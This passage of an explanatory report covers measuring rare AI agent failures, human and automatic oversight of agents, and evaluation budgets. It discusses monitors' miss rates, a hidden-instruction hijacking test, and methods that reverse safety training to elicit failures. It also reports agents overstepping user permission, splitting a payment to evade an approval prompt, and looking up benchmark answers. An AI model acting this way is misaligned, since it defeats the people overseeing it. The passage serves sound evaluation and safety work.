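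They start from each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour in one attempt. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

score = −ln(−ln p).

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This assumes that −log p for the most dangerous request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this illustrative case, it shrinks by a third.

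| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |

Here, an agent would look very safe in a test of 1,000 requests, but a test of 100,000 would probably include a request on which it fails about 0.2% of the time.

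The researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten because some forecasts missed by much more. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%.

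In most of these experiments, "failure" meant writing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without generating any text. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses per request and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

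A fit to ten points depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, so it can't account for attackers who change their approach or customers who find a new use for the agent. The method is better suited to showing that risk will grow with use than to proving that the risk will stay below 1 in 3.5 million.

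### Three methods from 2026

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, trains a proposal model for importance sampling. In each round, the current proposal generates a batch of outputs. Training then adjusts the proposal's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to raise a stand-in score for the failure, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty gets stronger when a few outputs start to dominate the estimate.

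The stand-in doesn't have to match the failure exactly. For example, if an agent fails by gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the stand-in could reward writing the delete command, which is a necessary step.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token in an output of up to 50 tokens, because the researchers could work out the true rates of such events independently. For GPT-2 Small and events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, direct sampling needed on average over 800 times as much computing as the method, even when the method's total included training the proposal.

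The accuracy was modest. With 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events on GPT-2 Small typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. If the estimate was 1 in 10 million, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 150 million to 1 in 670,000. That may be enough to tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, but not to compare two similar models. The method also requires training, which can take more computing than it saves. For events that required three words in a given order, the method used about as much computing as direct sampling when the rate was 3 in 100,000, and 59 times as much when it was 260 in 100,000.

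*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses partway through generating a batch of outputs, copies the ones that seem more likely to end in a failure, and drops some of the others. Suppose the failure is a toxic story, and the model has written the first lines of 100 stories, each representing 1% of the total probability. If two of them contain an insult, the method might continue with 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 of the other stories. Each copy with an insult then represents 0.04%, and each of the others 1.96%. If five of the copies with an insult and none of the other stories become toxic, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

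The gains so far are small. Given one story opening, TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but over 40 repeats its estimates still varied by more than the rate itself. That version selected which stories to copy first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score. A version that used only the toxicity score did worse than direct sampling.

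Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 outputs per estimate. At a failure rate of 2.6%, the estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points over five repeats. Plain counting would have a standard error of about 0.50 points, so the method was no more precise at that rate. At a rate of 0.25%, the estimates varied by 0.07 points, against about 0.16 for plain counting.

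However, the method has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, most versions of their method still gave estimates within 3% of the reference rate. Two methods that sample from a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, because their samples were concentrated on the more toxic stories that met the original threshold.

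Reichherzer and colleagues start from two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. They measure how the training changed the probability of each token, then reverse and exaggerate that change:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values give models that fail increasingly often. The method, called ALE, chooses a value of α at which failures are common but not close to saturation. It estimates the failure rate there and how fast the rate changes with α, then extrapolates the logarithm of the rate in a straight line back to the real models.

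If a hypothetical amplified model fails 12% of the time at α = 4.5 and the rate falls by a factor of five per step, the trained model, 5.5 steps away, fails about once in 58,000 attempts. If the true factor is six, the rate is 2.7 times lower, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate.

The researchers tested versions of Qwen3-8B on short pieces of code that could contain a security flaw. One task was to compare two secret codes without the time taken revealing anything about them. With 1,024 labelled outputs at the chosen setting, 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. At such rates, direct counting can require hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs.

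Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures, as in ordinary importance sampling, and sometimes ran into the problem of the blank names and wrong codes. In one task, none of the flawed programs from the trained model appeared among the amplified failures, and reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low. The straight line's estimate was only 31% too high. On the twelve estimates for longer pieces of code, the line's worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

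Underestimating a failure rate can be much worse than overestimating it by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low might persuade the airline to remove the clerk, while one ten times too high would lead to some unnecessary checks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a measure of error that lets evaluators choose how heavily to penalise underestimates and overestimates. The measure also gives a finite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero, for which some common measures are undefined. In tests on small models that output a single token, a method that tends to overestimate ranked best when underestimates were heavily penalised. The paper's own, less biased method was generally better when both errors counted about equally.

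### From single outputs to agents

None of these studies tested an agent that takes many steps in an environment. Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to examine actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and they warn that the answers might not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations. The other studies graded single pieces of text or code.

In principle, importance sampling can cover a whole run. The probability of a run is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. If the original model and the proposal work in the same environment, the same actions get the same responses with equal probability, so the environment's probabilities cancel out of the importance weight. This also holds for a simulated passenger, as long as the evaluator doesn't change the model that plays her.

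The length of a run is a bigger obstacle. A run of 15 tool calls might contain 3,000 tokens. If the proposal makes each token of a failed run 1% more likely, the whole run becomes about 9 trillion times more likely. Small differences between failed runs can therefore leave one or two of them with nearly all the weight. If the airline can't see the model's token probabilities, it would also have to ask the developer to calculate the weights.

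Changing the model doesn't help much when the failure depends on a rare event in the environment. Suppose the payment service sometimes times out after making a payment, so the agent tries again and pays twice. A more careless model would not make the timeouts more common.

The evaluator can instead cause the timeout in every run, then multiply the rate of double payments in those runs by the frequency of timeouts in real use. If the agent pays twice in 9 of 300 such runs, and the timeout occurs in 1 in 10,000 real payments, the estimated rate of double payments from this cause is 3% × 1/10,000, or 3 in a million. This is importance sampling applied to the environment, and it requires no access to the model's probabilities. The airline can get the frequency of timeouts from its own logs, but someone first has to think of testing for them.

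Weighted ensembles might handle failures that depend on both the agent and the environment, because each copied run continues with new random events in both. The evaluator would have to save the environment's state at each pause and copy it along with the run. This is possible with a copied database or a virtual machine, but not with a live website.

To prevent cancelled flights, the airline can program the booking system to reject any call that cancels more than ten bookings unless a clerk has approved it. This is easier than trying to measure a rate of 1 in 3.5 million, because a few dozen deliberate attempts can show whether a fixed rule in ordinary software works. The rule should count all of the agent's recent cancellations together. Otherwise, the agent could empty a flight one booking at a time, just as it got €160 past the approval prompt in two payments of €80.

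## Measuring the person and the agent together

Requiring a clerk to approve mass cancellations protects passengers only if the clerk notices when something is wrong. The first section assumed, for illustration, that she stops 15 of the booking agent's 20 wrong refunds a day, or 75%. In the experiments published so far, people caught a much smaller share of errors.

### Planting a known error

The clerk's own log can't show her catch rate. If she rejected 30 refunds last month, she may have stopped 30 of 40 wrong ones or 30 of 300, because nobody counted the errors she missed. An evaluator who wants the rate has to plant errors and see what happens to them:

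1. Collect wrong actions, ideally mistakes that the agent made in earlier test runs, so that they resemble its real errors.
2. Slip one into the clerk's ordinary work at a random point, without telling her which behaviour is under test.
3. Make sure that approving it has no effect, and record whether she stops it.
4. Count the correct actions that she stops as well.

The last count is necessary because a clerk who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

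A clerk will look for wrong refunds if she knows the test is about them or if the planted errors are too frequent. The agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, so if 10% of the refunds on her screen are wrong, she is no longer doing her usual job. Planting one error a day avoids this, but planting 40 then takes about two months. If she stops 30 of the 40, her catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%.

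The rate also depends on the kind of error. Most clerks would probably notice a refund of €800 for an €80 bag, but not one of €80 to the wrong card. An average over both kinds is of little use unless the planted errors occur in the same proportions as the agent's real ones, so the airline should report each kind separately.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

The largest experiment of this type comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to require the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, the company made *auto mode* the default on several plans. In this mode, a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the user sees far fewer approval prompts.

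Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study behind that decision. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew it as a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved it. The automatic check then judged the same commands.

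The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both the automatic check and a person, the two together would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point. One reason is that the commands the check missed were also harder for people. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it let through. An airline that puts an automatic check in front of its clerk should therefore test her on errors the check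 has missed, because her catch rate on errors in general would overstate her contribution.

People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. A clerk who approves refunds all day and spends 30 seconds on each would get through 50 prompts in 25 minutes.

### What the 13.6% can support

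With 1,053 testers, chance could account for an error of only about two percentage points. The more serious weaknesses are that the vendor studied its own product, published the study to explain a decision it had already made, and earns more if people let the agent work longer.

The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who approved deleting a database on a borrowed test machine may have understood the command and not cared, which would make people look more careless than they are at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Having nothing to lose probably had the larger effect, so 13.6% may well be too low for developers guarding their own data. Their figure would have to be more than six times as high to match the check.

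The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one planted prompt, so the two figures come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the drop reflects who they were rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the planted prompt's position at random.

One planted prompt per person is also too few to show how the 13.6% arose. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every command and the other six read none, or perhaps everyone reads one command in seven. The two cases call for different remedies, since the airline could give the risky approvals to its careful clerks only in the first case. Two or three planted prompts per tester would have distinguished them, just as repeated runs do for agents A and C in the section on reliability.

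Finally, the study gives no false alarm rate for either the person or the check. A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands might also stop many harmless ones, and a person who stops few dangerous commands may at least let the work continue. For false alarm rates, we have to look at Anthropic's earlier tests.

### How often the automatic check is wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files, and edit those in the project, without a check. For all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a model first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a second, slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action.

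Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step gets rid of nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through.

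With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. They leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the ones a check would miss too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a pull request) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

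The 17% miss rate and the 11% from the August study are not a trend, because they were measured on different commands. The miss rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81.0% on tasks they had deliberately written to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the testers' sessions, but people chose their own mode, and the rates cover only flagged sessions. Auto mode's advantage could disappear across all sessions. If, for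 example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, such harm would be found in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto sessions. Anthropic could presumably settle this by calculating the actual rates across all sessions.

Another of the company's results is mostly about the agent. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other material that the agents read. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no check, so the newest models were resisting nearly all of these attacks on their own, and the test is weak evidence about the check. The 720 attempts also included only 72 attacks, each repeated ten times.

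In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, whose title comes from Anthropic, Willison (2026) accepts that making people click "OK" over and over doesn't make an agent safe. Willison, a programmer who has written for years about attacks on agents, also points out that the check still misses 11%, and he wants independent confirmation of the results. He prefers to run agents where they can't access anything they could damage. That is sensible for a coding agent but harder to do with a booking agent whose job is to pay out money.

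Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Defects that nothing reveals

An approval prompt gives the reviewer one command and a few seconds to judge it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better when they have the finished work in front of them and as much time as they like. The 36 participants could all program in Python.

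Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, an error that the tests did not catch. Participants had to make the code pass the tests before handing it in, but were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

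One task was to calculate the balance on a gym member's account by subtracting refunds from charges. The defective code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking reviewers how sure they are can't replace planting errors. Measurements of eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate good reviews from bad ones either.

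The researchers also traced where each review broke down.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had proof of the error on their screens but didn't see what it meant. So a log showing that the clerk opened the booking and scrolled through the fare rules is weak evidence that she reviewed the refund.

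Reviews that ended with a fix took an average of 10.8 minutes, and those that missed the defect took 5.8. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have caught the missed defects. But people who found a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking.

The catch rate varied widely by defect. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases (75%), but only 1 of 12 (8%) fixed code that merged two gym classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The 39% is an average over six defects the researchers happened to choose, and with six others it might have been 20% or 60%. Programming experience helped, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

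Two other results suggest how attention could be improved and how quickly it fades. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but they aimed their checks better. Some of the improvement may be due to practice. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers rightly call it suggestive.

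The airline's planted errors may therefore keep the clerk alert, especially if she learns afterwards which ones she missed. If they do, the measured catch rate applies only while the airline keeps planting errors.

Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, an unusually high share that probably helped the participants by soon giving them reason to be suspicious. But they had less reason to check the code because nothing depended on it, and one participant said they would check more when the stakes were high. Real projects are also much larger than the single functions used in the experiment.

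### Reviewing work that nobody watched

Many people will give an agent a task, do something else and come back to a result, which the agent's trajectory should help them check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

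In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. The screen showed the full record of the agent's steps, but it was long and repetitive, and many participants checked only the final answer.

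The second study compared three ways to summarise the record: a flowchart of the steps, a text with citations linking each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so this ranking is only tentative. The participants' comments are perhaps more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a process look more reasonable because it leaves out the details that contain the error.

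The researchers then built the specification into a new interface that linked each requirement to the evidence, and compared it with the ordinary interface. Each participant used each interface to judge two right answers and two wrong ones, with about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
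| Time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface because they rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. They also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

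The new interface made people faster at finding errors, but also more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements caused the added confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly believed it had met got them too. With only 12 participants, none of these differences is certain. But a designer who had asked only whether users felt better informed would have called the new interface a success, even though it didn't raise the share of errors they caught.

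The airline's approval screen could have the same fault. If it shows "Fare rules checked ✓" because the agent reported checking them, any mistake the agent made reaches the clerk marked as checked. The screen should show the rule and the booking record side by side so she can compare them.

### Why review time belongs in the score

A person and an agent together may produce worse work than one of them would alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together may also take longer. An agent that finishes a job in two minutes saves no time if the person needs ten minutes to check it and could have done it herself in eight.

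People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

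The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. METR considered these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks they might have had to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the real time saving was probably larger. The first trial's method is still valuable because it measured the person's whole working time, including time spent instructing the agent and reading and repairing its output.

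Counts of output don't measure the person and the agent together. Anthropic reports that people in companies who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may make them more productive, or the most productive developers may have adopted it first. Either way, somebody has to review the extra pull requests, and the figure doesn't include the reviewer's time.

The booking agent, again with illustrative figures, shows how much the results depend on the person's review. The airline gets 1,000 refund requests. The clerk working alone takes six minutes per request and gets 1% wrong, while the agent gets 2% wrong. A test with planted errors has shown that her 30-second approvals stop only 3 of 20 wrong refunds, not the 15 the airline had assumed. If she takes three minutes and reads the booking first, she stops 15. The last two columns add her time to the time the airline later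 spends on each wrong refund that went out.

| Arrangement | Clerk's time | Wrong refunds that go out | Total at 1 hour per error | Total at 10 hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 100 hours | 10 | 110 hours | 200 hours |
| Agent, no review | 0 hours | 20 | 20 hours | 200 hours |
| Agent, 30-second approval | 8 hours | 17 | 25 hours | 178 hours |
| Agent, 3-minute review | 50 hours | 5 | 55 hours | 100 hours |

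If an error wastes one hour, the airline should let the agent work alone. If it wastes ten, the careful review is by far the best choice. The quick approval, the option most software offers, is best only if an error wastes between about 2.8 and 3.5 hours.

The agent alone would score 98% in three of the four rows. To compare two agents, the airline should therefore test its clerks working with each one, and report the staff hours per 1,000 requests and the errors that went out. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes could still be the better purchase if its mistakes are easy to see.

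### Weak people or weak prompts

People stopped 14% of dangerous commands, 39% of silent defects and 54% of wrong answers, and they felt confident about many of those they missed. A reader might conclude from these results that human review is a weak protection and that companies should rely on automatic checks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws a different conclusion from similar evidence, arguing that the current design of agents makes people bad at overseeing them. Agents produce more material than anyone can read, interrupt when it suits their own process, and take over the work that would have kept up people's skill at judging it. The paper proposes designing for the reviewer, with pauses at the points that matter, training to recognise fatigue, and staff rotation. On this view, the 13.6% figure reflects the approval prompt more than the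 person responding to it.

Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Users reject 3% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. Evidently, the same people who approve commands without much scrutiny read the plans. A plan comes once, at the beginning, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about.

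But a rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch, because a user may reject a plan when she has changed her mind or prefers another approach. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do. Most commands are harmless, so rejecting 3% of them could be about right. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a user who rejects 3% of all commands may have stopped every dangerous one or none. The gap between 39% and 3% shows that people engage with plans, but not whether they would find a dangerous step in one.

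Developers' accounts of how they work also fit the argument about design. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers described setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it, and reviewing the result. Planted commands test only a small part of this. A developer who has never given the agent the password to the live database doesn't need to notice a command that would delete it. But the developers also described shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct. Participants in the silent-defect experiment took the same shortcut, even though the instructions had warned them against it.

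That experiment is the main reason not to put all the blame on prompts. Participants had a written list of requirements, a short piece of code, no deadline and no series of 50 interruptions, yet they missed 61% of the defects. In the browser study, participants had several minutes and knew that their only job was to judge whether the answer was right, yet they missed 46% of the wrong answers. The three catch rates come from different people and different errors, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 14% and 54% is due to the form of review. Repeated prompts are probably the worst form, and reviewers using better forms probably still miss a large share of subtle errors.

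An experiment could separate the two explanations. The evaluator would show comparable clerks the same dangerous step, such as paying a refund to a card that doesn't belong to the passenger, either as the fiftieth approval prompt of the morning, as one line in a plan, or in a summary of finished work. If clerks rarely caught it in any of these forms, the airline would have to rely on fixed rules and automatic checks. If they caught it much more often in the plan, the airline should shift their attention to reviewing plans. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for agents.

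Automatic checks could also change how well people review an agent's actions. The testers in the August study used the older setup, which prompted them for every command. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approvals only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person who sees two prompts a day, each with a reason to be suspicious, may read them much more carefully than one who sees 200, but may also have forgotten what the agent is working on. That person's catch rate is unknown, and the 0.6 percentage points that people added in the study shouldn't be used to estimate it.

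The prompts also don't protect people who have switched them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, and a quarter of the commands never reach them, they stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. The airline should count misses the same way. If its clerks can tick "approve all refunds for this passenger", a planted error approved that way is a miss, even though no clerk saw it.

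## Choosing how much to test for a given budget

The cost of an evaluation is a product of several numbers:

cost = tasks × repetitions × conditions × agents × (cost of a run + cost of grading it).

Suppose the airline compares three booking agents on 500 tasks. Each agent runs every task five times with a clerk on duty and five times with the clerk away, which makes 15,000 runs. At €0.40 a run, the runs cost €6,000. If a clerk who earns €30 an hour spends ten minutes grading each run, grading takes 2,500 hours and costs €75,000. Few companies would pay that, so most have to decide which tasks, repetitions or checks to leave out.

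### What large evaluations cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Testing one agent on the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and testing it on the most expensive, in which agents operate websites, cost over $450. HAL includes no test of Claude Opus 4.1 on the website benchmark because the expected cost was about $20,000.

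For that money, HAL generally ran each agent once per task, so its results provide little evidence about consistency. Five runs per task would have cost about $200,000.

Newer models can cost much more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 with three recent frontier models. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 professional tasks, at about $10,900, or $23 a task. A team that repeats the test after every prompt change pays this each time.

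A more expensive agent isn't always better. HAL found that in 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it. On the website benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. These were models from 2025, but it still makes sense to test the cheap settings first.

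### Reading the logs before buying more runs

Some of HAL's most useful findings came from logs of runs that the researchers had already paid for. They used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks, and checked 1,634 runs from three of those benchmarks against a rubric.

Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. In eight cases, agents answered research questions by finding the benchmark's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed runs on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. More runs would have measured the effect of these obstacles more precisely but would not have removed them.

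The most wasteful problem was in a scaffold from τ-bench's official software. Its prompt included test tasks as worked examples, so the agent had seen some of the answers. The researchers discovered this after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. Reading the logs of 20 pilot runs might have revealed the problem for a few dollars.

The researchers checked only flagged logs by hand, so the airline should also have someone read a few that the model did not flag.

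### More tasks or more repetitions

Once the test works, the airline can spend its money on new tasks or on repeating the ones it has. Two kinds of variation affect this choice. An agent's true success rate differs from task to task, which is the variance between tasks. The result of a single run also varies around the true rate for its task, which is the variance within tasks. If the evaluator draws T tasks at random and runs each one K times, then

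variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / T.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Repetition reduces only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The three agents from the section on reliability are all 90% accurate, but agent A can fail on any task, agent B can fail on half of the tasks, and agent C always fails on the same tenth. The last two columns show the standard error, in percentage points, for two ways of using 500 runs.

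| Agent | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks | 500 tasks, one run each | 100 tasks, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

For a given number of runs, using new tasks estimates the average at least as precisely as repeating tasks. But the airline can distinguish the three agents only by repeating tasks, which raises the standard error for agent B by 0.3 points. The airline could also run 400 tasks once and repeat 25 of them four more times. This gives a standard error of about 1.5 points and a rough idea of how consistent the agent is.

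Published standard errors don't always include both kinds of variation. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research, calculates its standard errors only from repeated runs of the same tasks. These errors measure how much the score would change if someone repeated the test on the same tasks. For agent C that change is zero, although its score on 100 different tasks could easily be three points higher or lower.

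Real agents differ in how much of their variation is between tasks and how much is within them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, and variation within tasks made up about a third of the total. By the formula, this agent's standard error would be about 3.0 points with four runs on each of 128 tasks, and 1.75 with one run on each of 512 tasks.

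In *AgentLens* (2026), by contrast, a mid-range model run five times on each of 32 test cases got mixed results on 16 of them. An evaluator who knows which cases are unstable can concentrate repeat runs on them, as long as she doesn't then treat those cases as typical.

The airline can estimate its own split from a pilot with at least three runs of each task. It calculates the variance of the runs within each task and averages these variances. It then takes the variance of the tasks' average scores and subtracts the average within-task variance divided by K, the number of runs per task, to remove the variation that chance alone would produce. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a similar calculation to compare agent configurations. It warns that an agent can finish a run without seriously attempting the task, and it analyses such runs separately so that a crash isn't mistaken for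 ordinary inconsistency.

### When new tasks are expensive

The comparison so far assumes that the tasks already exist. Someone has to write each new one, work out its target state and check it. Counting that work, the most efficient number of repetitions is

K = √[(variance within / variance between) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)].

If a new task costs €10 and a run costs €0.40, the formula gives about 14 repetitions per task for agent B. With €1,000, the airline could write 96 tasks and run each once, for a standard error of 3.1 points, or write 64 tasks and run each 14 times, for a standard error of 1.6 points. At these prices, repeating tasks estimates even the average more precisely, but the smaller set of tasks covers fewer situations.

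Small differences between agents are expensive to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting an improvement of two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the benchmark. Detecting one point takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. At the prices Shi and colleagues give, nine runs cost between $6,400 and $8,400 for each agent.

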